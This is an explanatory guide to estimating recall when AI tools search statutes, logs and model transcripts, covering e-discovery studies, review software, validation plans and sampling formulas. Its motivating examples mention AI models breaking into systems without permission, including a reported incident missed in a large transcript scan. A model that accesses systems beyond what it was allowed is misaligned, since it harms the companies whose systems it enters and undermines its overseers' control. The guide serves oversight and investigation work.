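# Measuring recall when AI tools search for safety obligations and evidence

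## What recall measures and why AI searches need it

Recall is the share of relevant items in a collection that a search finds. If a body of law contains 40 duties that bind a company and the company's search finds 30 of them, its recall is 75%. The measure comes from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, and lawyers adopted it when they began to search company records by computer. It now matters to people who use AI tools to look for material about AI, because many of them need every relevant item, not just a few good examples.

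A developer of AI models, for instance, wants a list of every legal duty that applies to it, and gives a language model several thousand pages of statutes, regulations and guidance to search. An investigator wants every case in which a model broke into a system without permission. The evidence is in transcripts, which record a model's inputs, outputs and actions in each run. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set containing another incident. A regulator wants every harmful output in a chatbot's logs. Regulators have already begun to secure such material. Reuters' *EU orders X to keep Grok documents for longer* (2026) reports that the European Commission told Elon Musk's company X to keep all documents relating to its chatbot Grok after the chatbot produced sexualised images. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over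 recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The basic quantities

The collection is the whole set of items that a claim of completeness covers. An item is relevant (lawyers say "responsive") if it meets the written definition of what the search is for. Suppose the investigator's collection holds 10,000 transcripts, and 200 of them show a break-in. The AI tool returns 150 transcripts, of which 120 are relevant.

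| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Left out (the discard set) | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Precision, the share of the returned items that are relevant, is 120 out of 150, or 80%. Prevalence, the share of the whole collection that is relevant, is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Lawyers call this richness. The discard set is everything the search left out. Elusion, the share of the discard set that is relevant, is 80 out of 9,850, or about 0.8%.

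People easily misread that last figure. An elusion of 0.8% sounds like a nearly perfect search, yet this search missed two relevant transcripts in every five. Elusion divides the missed items by the size of the discard set, while recall depends on how the missed items compare with all the relevant ones:

recall = 1 − (elusion × size of discard set) ÷ (number of relevant items)

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. A collection of a million documents contains 100,000 relevant ones. The review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and discards the other 900,000 with an elusion of 5%. The discard set still contains 45,000 relevant documents, so recall is only 55%.

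Recall also means little unless we know roughly how much the search returned. A tool that returned all 10,000 transcripts would have 100% recall but only 2% precision, and it would save no work. Broadening a search tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Precision is easy to measure because the investigator would read the 150 returned transcripts anyway and only has to count the relevant ones. That count, 120, is also the numerator of recall. But the denominator includes the 80 missed transcripts, which are scattered among 9,850 that nobody has read. Reading all of them would defeat the purpose of the tool, and a random sample of 100 would contain, on average, less than one relevant transcript. The rarer the relevant items, the larger the sample has to be. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that a sample needs roughly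 385 relevant documents to estimate recall within five percentage points at 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 1%, that means labelling about 38,500 documents.

### What searchers believe about their own recall

Recall is expensive to measure, and a well-known experiment suggests that even experienced people cannot judge it from the results instead. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. The test collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit.

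The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the software, turned each request into queries and sent the lawyers copies of the documents they found. The lawyers rated every document and asked for more searches until they were satisfied, which they confirmed in writing. They had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, so when they stopped, they believed they had found at least that many.

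Blair and Maron measured recall only after that point. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. They instead sampled the parts of the unretrieved material where they expected to find relevant documents. For example, if a successful query required four terms, they sampled documents that contained only three of them. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results.

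Blair and Maron scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their method. Across the 40, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%, with recall for individual requests ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. These recall figures are upper limits because they leave out relevant documents outside the sampled parts. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of what the lawyers had missed.

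The main cause was that people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and the relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that brought up further relevant documents. They also spent more than 40 hours tracing one technical device through five different names, and stopped because they ran out of time.

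The size of the collection lowered recall further. A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so searchers added more words to shorten the list, and each added word also excluded relevant documents. Blair and Maron calculated the effect, assuming that the words occur independently. Suppose a searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, and the corresponding probabilities for the second word are 0.5 and 0.6. A query that requires both words then finds a given relevant document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. With five required words and all ten probabilities set at a generous 0.7, the probability falls below 3%.

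The lawyers could not see any of this because they saw only the retrieved documents, about four-fifths of which were relevant. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, attributed their confidence to what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance", the impression that little remains hidden when a search finds plenty on a subject. Recall was low not simply because paralegals ran the searches for the lawyers. When a lawyer searched directly on five of the requests, average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few requests. Searchers also overestimated their recall in a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly, cited by Grossman and Cormack (2020) in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. Most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average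 recall was 7%.

The information scientist Gerard Salton replied to Blair and Maron that the operation of STAIRS was typical of the automatic text search systems then in use (Salton, 1986). He did not dispute their 20% recall figure. His point may defend STAIRS, but it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on such a system for a complete answer. IBM had claimed internal results of 80–90% recall. Blair's retrospective suggests one way recall figures can differ so much. An evaluator who makes little effort to find the missed documents will find few of them, which raises the recall estimate. A vendor's recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the evaluator searched for missed documents.

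The vocabulary problem is certainly smaller for AI tools in 2026, since a language model can recognise an "unfortunate situation" as an accident. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software vendor Relativity, cite a Relativity study in which a generative AI system's recall was 96% and that of human reviewers was about 55%. But a good result on one collection is weak evidence about another. The encouraging tests of full-text search before Blair and Maron's had used fewer than 760 documents. Even with a good tool, you can't tell from a list of results what the search missed.

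### Three kinds of review software

Lawyers use the term technology-assisted review (TAR) for document review in which software predicts which documents are relevant. People who answer requests for government documents and researchers who compile systematic reviews of medical studies use the same methods. The tools leave items unread in different ways, which affects where relevant items are missed.

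In "TAR 1", the oldest commercial form, people train a model once and then apply it. Reviewers label a set of training documents as relevant or not, and the software learns which language features go with each label. Reviewers also label a control set that isn't used for training and compare their labels with the model's predictions. If the match is poor, they add training documents and try again. Once more examples stop helping, they stop training and use the model to score the entire collection. Documents above a cutoff go to human reviewers, often a cheaper second team, or in some cases directly to the opposing party. Everything below the cutoff is discarded unread, so recall depends heavily on where the cutoff is.

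"TAR 2", or continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. It can start from a single relevant document, even an invented one. The software ranks the rest, reviewers label some of the highest-ranked documents, and the model uses those labels to rank the remainder again. The reviewers continue until the top of the ranking contains very few relevant documents and those few are neither new nor important. Grossman and Cormack, who own the trademark "Continuous Active Learning", considered it in 2020 the most effective method when people read every document before handing it over. With this method, recall depends on when the reviewers stop. Their labels come mostly from documents that the model had ranked highly, so they cannot simply stand in for a random sample of what is left.

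With a language model, the user describes what counts as relevant in a prompt instead of labeling training documents, and the model classifies each document by that description. People label a control set without seeing the model's answers, then revise the prompt until the model's labels agree well enough with theirs. Ahmadia and colleagues note that the first commercial products follow the TAR 1 sequence with a language model in place of the older classifier. Such a search takes little effort to set up, but it can miss every incident of a kind the prompt doesn't describe. An AI agent that writes its own queries and reads only the hits has a further weakness because, much like the paralegals at the STAIRS terminal, it never looks at most of the collection.

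### Why lawyers measured recall first

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that holds the documents does the searching. The side that asked never sees what the search discarded, but it has every reason to suspect that something is missing, and it can complain to a judge. There was also money to pay for measuring recall. Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Blair later explained that the company behind it could justify the expense because $237 million was at stake in the lawsuit, which was over the building of San Francisco's BART transit system.

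Even so, the practice spread slowly. While people read every page, lawyers rarely questioned whether the reading was complete, and in 2007 a survey by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, still described quality checks based on sampling as "relatively unknown" in ordinary reviews. Ahmadia and colleagues attribute the change largely to the software. Lawyers could not see how it reached its decisions, so opponents asked for proof that it worked, and when an American court first approved its use, in 2012, the judge relied on the quality checks that came with it. Public research also helped. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the TREC Legal Track, which compared search methods against a common set of relevance labels. Keyword searches averaged 57% recall in its first year, then 22% and 24% in the next two, so Blair and Maron's result was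 not an isolated one.

US federal law does not require 100% recall in a search for documents requested in a lawsuit. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies it to the best of their knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry". The rule applies the words "complete and correct" only to disclosures, the information that each side must provide without being asked. Some plaintiffs' lawyers have argued that responses to requests must meet the same test, but the Drug and Device Law Blog (2019) rejects that reading, and the wording of the rule supports the blog. The official committee note refers to "a reasonable effort" to see that the client has provided the relevant documents. What counts as reasonable varies with the case, because the rule limits discovery to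 what is proportional to the case's needs, given factors such as the sum in dispute, the parties' resources and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

That standard suits a dispute in which many documents bear on the same point and a judge can order another search. It also suits the regulator's search of chatbot logs fairly well, if the aim is to show a pattern of harm. It is less suitable for the developer listing its legal duties, because a law missed by the search still binds the developer, however reasonable the search was.

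## Deciding what is searched, what counts and which misses matter

A recall figure depends on choices that a team can change after seeing the result. If the figure is disappointing, the team can drop the badly scanned files from the collection, count incidents instead of transcripts, decide that the missed items were marginal, or lower the target. Each change may seem sensible at the time. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend writing a validation plan before the search begins. In the plan, the team records its targets, how much statistical uncertainty it will accept, an early estimate of prevalence, who will label the validation sample, and which results will trigger more work. For a simple search, one page is enough.

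In the American lawsuit *James v. Cerebras*, the two sides agreed on a detailed plan of this kind, and the judge made it an order in July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI to review documents must disclose the model and its version, how it chose the documents the model will see, every prompt, and how it will test the result. If it changes a prompt, it has three business days to send the other side a marked-up copy. A developer that searches its own records has no opponent to hold it to a plan, so a dated, written plan matters more.

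### Listing the collection

Auditors have a similar problem with debts that a company has left out of its books. An auditor who samples the entries in the books will never find them, however large the sample. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US regulator PCAOB, directs auditors to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded purchases in the company's later payments and for unrecorded sales in its shipping documents.

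In the earlier example, the investigator had 10,000 transcripts, and the search found 120 of the 200 that showed a break-in. Suppose another 1,000 transcripts are on a server that nobody listed, and 50 of them also show break-ins. Recall across all 11,000 transcripts is then 120 out of 250, or 48%. A sample from the listed 10,000 will still give an estimate of about 60%, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise without accounting for the unlisted transcripts.

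The plan should therefore list every source and compare the list with a record kept for another purpose. For transcripts, that could be the billing or scheduling log of the computers that ran the model. If the log shows 11,000 runs and the collection holds 10,000 transcripts, the team has 1,000 runs to explain. For laws, it could be an official register of legislation. A second list exported from the same database is no use because it has the same gaps. Even Anthropic, a leading laboratory, missed part of its own records in its first scan.

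Borrowing a legal protocol won't by itself fill this gap. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol for lawyers assumes that someone has already established that the collection is complete. Schieneman and Gricks (2013), in *The Implications of Rule 26(g)*, set out a broader duty for the lawyer to know how each step, including collection, affects what the other side receives.

The tool can't read some items in the collection. The *Cerebras* order requires each side to name the file types it excludes from AI review, such as images, spreadsheets and poorly scanned pages, and to explain how it will review them instead. With transcripts, the unreadable items might be screenshots or runs too long for the model to process at once. Unless someone reviews these another way, any relevant items among them count as missed.

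### Recall from end to end

A filter that runs before the AI tool can hide misses in the same way. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and the search has three steps.

| Step | Share of relevant documents kept | Relevant documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 80% | 800 |
| AI tool | 90% of those | 720 |
| Human review | 95% of those | 684 |

End-to-end recall is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%. But if the team draws its validation sample only from documents that passed the filter, it will divide the 684 by 800 instead of 1,000 and report 85.5%. That figure leaves out the 200 relevant documents that the filter removed, so a team aiming for 80% would wrongly conclude that it had met its target.

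Grossman and Cormack define end-to-end recall as the fraction of relevant documents in the whole collection that the process ultimately labels relevant. In their example, each of the three steps keeps 85% of the relevant documents that reach it, so end-to-end recall is only 61%. Without the keyword step it would be 72%. They therefore advise against filtering by keyword before TAR unless cost or technical limits make it necessary, in which case they suggest very broad keywords.

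They also point to a 2013 ruling in litigation over Biomet hip implants, in which the court seems to have confused the two measures. It concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents", but the keyword filter's estimated recall was only about 60%, and the later steps could only reduce it. Courts still permit such filters. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* allowed search terms to be used to filter documents before a generative AI tool reviewed them.

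The multiplication is exact only if each percentage is measured on the relevant items that survived the previous step. A vendor's 90%, measured on a different collection, may not hold for documents that have already passed a keyword filter. It is safer to measure the whole process directly by sampling from the full collection, including the documents the filter removed.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample across the full collection as the default, because it is simple and directly measures the overall result. Grossman and Cormack instead take separate samples of the documents rejected by the keywords, the AI tool and the human reviewers. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) also has separate tests for documents excluded by search terms, documents excluded by metadata, and the review itself. When a filter comes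 first, separate samples seem worth the extra work, because they show which step lost the documents and a bad keyword list is easy to fix.

### Choosing what to count

The investigator's 200 relevant transcripts may not come from 200 separate incidents. Suppose they come from ten, one with 110 transcripts and nine with ten each. The search found 120 transcripts, so recall by transcript is 60%. If those were all 110 from the large incident and all ten from one small incident, the search found two of the ten incidents, and recall by incident is 20%. If they included at least one transcript from every incident, recall by incident is 100%.

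The right unit depends on what the list is for. If a regulator wants to know how many incidents occurred, the incident is the natural unit, and one transcript may be enough to lead someone to the rest of the incident. If the developer has to notify every company whose systems the model entered, the developer may need every run. A plan that counts incidents should state how much of an incident the search has to find and when two runs belong to the same incident. Otherwise a team could raise its recall by merging a missed incident with one it had found.

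The unit also affects the sampling. A randomly drawn relevant transcript is 11 times as likely to come from the incident with 110 runs as from any one of the small incidents. The share of sampled relevant transcripts that the search found therefore estimates recall by transcript, which can differ greatly from recall by incident.

If a tool that searches laws finds a statute containing 30 duties but lists only 12 of them, its recall is 100% by document and 40% by duty. A developer that wants to comply needs to know its recall by duty.

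Lawyers face the same choice with emails and chats. Under Grossman and Cormack's protocol, an attachment doesn't count as relevant just because its email is. eDiscovery Today reports that the *Cerebras* order forbids the parties to split chats into files covering less than 24 hours of conversation. A regulator reading chatbot logs has similar reasons to avoid judging single messages, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as an answer to the question before it.

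### Defining relevance and separating critical items

Anyone labeling transcripts for "every case in which a model broke into a system without permission" has to decide whether to count failed attempts, or a model that found a password and never used it. These decisions can change the measured recall. Suppose there are 200 relevant transcripts when failed attempts are excluded, and a search returns 120 of them, for a recall of 60%. If failed attempts count and there are 300 of them, the collection contains 500 relevant transcripts. A search that returned the same 120 and none of the failed attempts would then have a recall of 24%.

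The written definition should settle such cases before anyone sees the results. It should also be separate from the AI tool's prompt, because the team will revise the prompt as it tunes the tool. If the definition changes too, recall before and after the revision will measure different things.

Even with a good definition, recall counts all relevant items equally. Suppose ten of the 200 break-ins hit outside companies and 190 stayed inside the developer's own test systems. A search that finds the 190 and misses the ten has 95% recall overall but 0% recall for the cases that matter most. This would almost never happen if misses were random, but they tend to cluster, because a tool that overlooks one unusual item will probably overlook others like it. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical search resemble one another and may be only marginally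 important, while a minority look different and matter a great deal. They consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves out that minority, whatever its recall.

*FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), an article written from the perspective of the party that hands over documents, disputes that this risk is serious. It draws on an analysis by Herbert Roitblat to argue that a well-trained TAR model with 80% recall is very unlikely to have missed any important facts. A calculation shows how this could be true. If a fact appears in three relevant documents and the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

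Buchanan, Forrest and Webber (2019) replied from the receiving party's side, in an article with the same main title. They objected that documents are not interchangeable just because they contain the same facts. The same words can support one inference in a document written years before a product recall and a very different one in a document written shortly after it. The inference can also depend on whose files the document is in.

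The calculation also assumes that the chances of missing each document are independent, which may not be true. In the STAIRS experiment, the people closest to the accident avoided the word "accident", so a search that missed one of their documents was likely to miss the others. Some facts also appear only once, as when a legal duty rests on a single provision or a break-in leaves a single transcript. At 80% recall, a search has a one-in-five chance of missing an average item of that kind.

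Critical items need their own written definition and their own target. Here too, investigators can partly follow auditors, who under the PCAOB's standard examine every item for which they are unwilling to accept the risk of sampling, and sample only from the rest. Auditors can often identify these items in advance because the largest sums are visible in the accounts. Investigators can't tell which unread transcript is critical, but they can often identify groups where critical items are more likely, such as runs in which the model had internet access. The plan can list those groups and require people to read every transcript in them.

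### Is 75% or 80% enough?

Lawyers often treat a review as complete once recall reaches a fixed figure, usually 75% or 80%. Choosing the figure in advance helps because everyone knows when the review is done, and the team can't decide afterward that whatever it achieved was enough. The same figure can also apply to both people and software. Bauer (2018) reports that at least one court has proposed statistical tests for manual review too, with recommended values for a high-quality review.

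Ahmadia and colleagues call the fixed threshold a misconception. They argue that the target should depend on the stakes and that recall should always be judged alongside precision. Grossman and Cormack trace the similar figure of 70% to research on human disagreement. When two equally competent teams review the same documents, each marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents the other marked. A good review therefore scores about 70% against another team's labels. Lawyers turned that observation into a pass mark, which some use to demand unachievable results and others use to excuse incomplete work. In Grossman and Cormack's protocol, a recall estimate of 70–80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. That judgment also depends on how many documents the review missed and whether they were new or important.

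Robert Illman, a California magistrate judge, has handled the question in two ways. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), as summarised by the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five. If those margins applied to recall, the sample would need about 3,400 relevant documents under the plaintiffs' proposal and about 385 under the defendants', using the standard formula. Illman ordered each side to disclose its method and "the level of end-to-end recall", without imposing either proposal. Two years later, in *Cerebras*, he approved the parties' agreed figures of 95% confidence, a margin of two points and an elusion rate of at most 3%.

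The *Cerebras* ceiling on elusion is a poor substitute for a recall target when relevant items are rare. The investigator's search would pass easily with an elusion of 0.8%, even though its recall is only 60%. At a prevalence of 2%, a search that returned nothing would also pass, because its elusion would be 2%.

The objections are good reasons not to treat 80% recall as proof of success, but weaker reasons to set no minimum at all. A team can set a minimum for end-to-end recall according to the stakes and still fail any search that misses a critical item. It also has to decide whether the estimate itself or the lower end of the confidence interval must reach the minimum. In one example from Ahmadia and colleagues, the estimate is 67% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%, so with a minimum of 60%, the search would pass on the estimate but fail on the lower end. When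 misses could cause serious harm, the lower end is the safer test, although it requires a larger sample.

### Planning for failure

If the search falls short, Ahmadia and colleagues suggest lowering the cutoff, revising the prompt or reviewing the categories where the errors are concentrated. The team should then validate again on a fresh sample, because once it has used the missed items in the first sample to improve the prompt, the tool will probably do better on that sample than on the rest of the collection.

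They also advise lawyers to be careful about promising specific numbers before a review, or at least to keep the option of changing them for good cause. The two sides may reasonably accept a lower figure if further work would cost too much for what it would find. In a lawsuit, the other side can object to the change and a judge can decide. When a developer searches its own records, the people who want to lower the target may be those whose search failed to meet it, so the plan should name someone outside the team who must approve any change and record the reason.

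Repeated testing makes an inadequate search more likely to pass by luck. If the search has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the team makes changes that don't help and tests it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require the team to report all of them.

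## Estimating recall from a random sample

Suppose a developer keeps 200,000 incident records and uses an AI tool to search them for cases in which a model broke into a system. The tool flags 5,000 records and discards the other 195,000. To estimate recall, the developer needs to know how many relevant records are in each group. It can sample the whole collection, count the relevant records among those flagged and sample only the discarded ones, or take a separate sample from each group.

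### Sampling the whole collection

In the simplest design, the team draws records at random from all 200,000, labels them without knowing what the tool did with them, and then checks how many of the relevant ones the tool had flagged:

recall ≈ relevant records in the sample that the tool flagged ÷ all relevant records in the sample

If 2.4% of the collection is relevant, a sample of 1,900 records will contain about 45 relevant ones. If the tool flagged 38 of them, estimated recall is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 94%.

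A random sample gives an estimate of recall with little bias as long as the labels are right. Someone who labels too strictly will do so for both flagged and discarded records, so the errors partly cancel. The team can also use the sample to estimate prevalence and precision, and to compare several tools if it hasn't tuned any of them on that sample.

The drawback is that the team spends most of its effort on irrelevant records, so the design takes the least work when relevant items are common. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a quarter of the documents in a collection of one million are relevant. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 relevant documents, and the review found 350 of them, so estimated recall is 87.5%, give or take 3.3 points. If only 2% of the collection were relevant, the team would have to label 20,000 documents to get the same 400.

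### Counting the finds and sampling the discard set

Often people will read every flagged record anyway. They can then count the relevant ones and sample only the discard set:

missed ≈ size of discard set × relevant records in the sample ÷ size of sample

recall ≈ found ÷ (found + missed)

Suppose staff read the 5,000 flagged records and mark 4,000 as relevant. They also label a random sample of 1,500 of the 195,000 discarded records and find six relevant ones. The estimated number missed is 195,000 × 6 ÷ 1,500, or 780, and estimated recall is 4,000 ÷ 4,780, or about 84%.

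Elusion in this example is 6 out of 1,500, or 0.4%, but recall is about 84%, not 99.6%, because the 780 missed records are 16% of all the relevant records. If the tool had found only 780 relevant records instead of 4,000, elusion would still be 0.4%, but recall would be 50%.

The Biomet ruling probably rested on the same confusion, according to a guide for practitioners, The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023). The judge had seen an elusion range of 0.55% to 1.33%. That corresponded to 85,800 to 207,480 missed documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant ones in the whole collection.

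Counting the finds saves only some of the sampling, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rare missed records, which the team has to look for in the discard set under either design. For the same margin of error, the discard sample has to be roughly as large as a whole-collection sample multiplied by the recall. That saves about a sixth of the labels when recall is 84%, and half when it is 50%. The design therefore saves the most effort when counting the finds takes no extra work and recall is fairly low. Its weakness is that it assumes the staff labeled the flagged records correctly.

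### Sampling each group separately

If nobody plans to read all 5,000 flagged records, the team can sample those too. Suppose 320 of 400 sampled flagged records are relevant, and the discard sample is the same as before.

| | Records | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 4,000 |
| Discarded | 195,000 | 1,500 | 6 (0.4%) | 780 |
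| Total | 200,000 | 1,900 | | 4,780 |

The estimated recall is again 84%. The general formula allows any number of groups:

recall ≈ sum of (group size × relevant share of its sample) over the groups the search kept ÷ the same sum over all groups

The team has to scale the count from each sample up to the size of its group before adding the counts. Dividing the 320 relevant flagged records by all 326 relevant records in the two samples would give a recall of 98%. That is too high because the team sampled one in 12.5 of the flagged records but only one in 130 of the discarded ones, so each missed record in the sample represents about ten times as many records as each relevant flagged one.

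Separate samples are the best choice when the flagged set is too large to read in full or when the team wants to know which step lost the records. The team can also divide the discard set, for example by the score the tool gave each record, and sample more heavily where it expects misses. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) notes that such divisions improve the estimate if prevalence differs between the groups.

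Most of the labels should go to the discard set. The 400 flagged records leave it uncertain whether the tool found 3,800 relevant records or 4,200, but that changes recall by only about a point. The six relevant discards leave recall uncertain by more than 20 points. Webber found that allocating about 20% of the labels to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest gave close to the narrowest interval in a range of simulated searches. The Future Society/IEEE set default samples of 400 and 3,400, which gives the discard set an even larger share.

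Labeling the samples separately can introduce bias. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, points out that people may judge borderline documents differently when nearly all the documents they see are irrelevant. The team can avoid this by shuffling the samples of 400 and 1,500 into one batch before anyone reads them.

### How large the sample has to be

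The figure of 385 relevant items for a margin of five points comes from a standard formula for estimating a proportion:

sample size = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) ÷ margin²

Here R is the true recall, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The result is largest when R is 50%, where it is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385. This is the number of relevant records the sample must contain. Lawyers often read it as 385 documents of any kind, a mistake that Ahmadia and colleagues correct. To find how many records to sample at random from the whole collection, the team divides 385 by the prevalence. At 2%, it has to label 385 ÷ 0.02, or about 19,250 records. At the example's prevalence of 2.4%, it has to label about 16,000. At 0.1%, it would need 385,000 records, almost twice the size of the collection.

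The team needs fewer relevant records if recall is well above or below 50%. At 84% recall, about 207 are enough, which takes roughly 8,700 labels in the example. But the team doesn't know its recall beforehand, so 385 relevant records is the safe number to plan for. Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample.

Some lawyers hoped to avoid this effort by estimating the numerator and denominator of recall from two samples of 385 documents each, counting both relevant and irrelevant documents. Dimm describes Grossman and Cormack's simulation of such methods, in which 1% of documents were relevant. Most estimates should have been within five points of the true recall but were off by 25 points or more. Each sample would have contained about four relevant documents if drawn from the whole collection, and dividing one imprecise estimate by another gives an even less precise result.

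A team can do better by working backward from the recall it needs. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article by Lilith Bat-Leah for an association of e-discovery specialists, sets out a method that starts with the number of finds and the minimum acceptable recall. If the minimum in the running example is 75%, a search with 4,000 finds can have missed at most 4,000 ÷ 0.75 − 4,000, or 1,333 records, which is 0.68% of the discard set. The sample then has to be large enough for the upper end of the elusion interval to fall below 0.68%. If elusion is about 0.4%, that takes a discard sample of roughly 3,240 containing no more than 13 relevant records. The original sample of 1,500 was too small to show that recall met the minimum, even though the estimate was 84%. A careful team would sample somewhat more than 3,240 records, since a sample of that size could easily contain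 14 or 15 relevant ones by chance.

If the team only needs to decide whether recall is high enough, it may be able to stop sampling sooner. Dimm's procedure for a threshold of 75% first samples from the whole collection until the sample contains 25 relevant documents. The search passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise the team enlarges the sample to 50 relevant documents, then to 100, 200 and 400 if necessary, with new limits each time.

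Dimm chose the limits so that a search with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing over the whole sequence, and one with recall above 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. This avoids the problem of repeating the test until the search passes by luck. When true recall is 85%, the procedure needs about 87 relevant documents on average, or about 3,600 records at the prevalence in the example. Stopping early makes the estimate of recall less precise.

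### Putting an interval around the estimate

The estimate of 84% rests on six missed records, and another random sample of 1,500 could easily have contained three or ten. An exact binomial interval for 6 out of 1,500 runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, which corresponds to between about 290 and 1,690 missed records out of 195,000. Recall is therefore between 4,000 ÷ 5,690 and 4,000 ÷ 4,290, or roughly 70% to 93%. The calculation treats the 4,000 finds as exact, which makes little difference here.

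The interval extends 14 points below the estimate but only nine above it. Many statistical tools instead use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts the same margin. In the example, it gives about 73% to 95%. Both ends are too high, including the lower end, which a cautious team would use as its test.

There are two reasons for this. First, the number of missed records can't be less than zero but can be far higher than estimated, so recall can be further below the estimate than above it. Second, the approximation calculates its margin from the sample itself. If the sample contains too few missed records, the recall estimate is too high and the margin is too small. With one relevant record among the 1,500, the approximation would give a range of 91% to 103%. With none, it would give 100% plus or minus zero. This error matters most in searches for rare items.

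Webber compared nine interval methods in computer simulations of three settings: a broad mix of searches, large legal collections with few relevant documents, and small collections where the team samples a large share of the documents. For each setting, he generated 1,000 simulated searches with known recall, drew 1,000 samples from each, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true recall. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. The table shows the average rate for five of the methods.

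| Method | Broad mix | Large legal collections | Small collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proportion of relevant items, ignoring different sampling rates | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal approximation, adding one to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Koopman's method for a ratio of two proportions | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Beta-binomial with "half" prior | 95% | 95% | 95% |

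Average coverage makes the normal approximation look more reliable than it is. In the legal setting, its coverage typically differed from 95% by about 20 points, compared with 1.4 points for the beta-binomial method. The approximation often works well when the discard sample contains plenty of relevant documents, but fails badly when there are few. Evaluators can't tell from the sample alone which collections it will be inaccurate for, so Webber recommends the method that is most accurate overall.

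That is the beta-binomial method in the last row. For each group, it combines the sample with a weak starting assumption, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one. This gives a probability for each plausible number of relevant documents in the group. A computer draws one number for the found group and another for the discard set, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results leaves the interval. For the incident records, it runs from about 71% to 92%, close to the range calculated from the six missed records alone.

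The choice of method also changed real results when Webber recalculated intervals for the TREC Legal Track. For one 2009 entry with an estimated recall of 78%, the normal approximation gave an upper limit of 107%, although the team was known to have missed relevant documents. For another entry, with an estimate of 87%, the normal approximation gave an interval of 83% to 90%, while the beta-binomial interval was 62% to 88%. Despite these findings, The Future Society/IEEE recommended a symmetric margin in 2023.

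The recommended method is accurate on average but doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every collection. Webber recommends an exact method for anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum. He also found that the recall estimate itself tends to be too high when samples are small. In one of his scenarios, true recall was 25%, but samples of 100 from each group gave an average estimate of 31%. In the incident example, the bias is under half a percentage point.

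Webber also warns that reporting only the estimate rewards people for drawing smaller samples. With an elusion of 0.4%, a sample of 100 discarded records has about a two-in-three chance of containing no relevant ones, which would make the estimated recall 100%. Reporting the interval too removes that advantage because a smaller sample produces a much wider interval.

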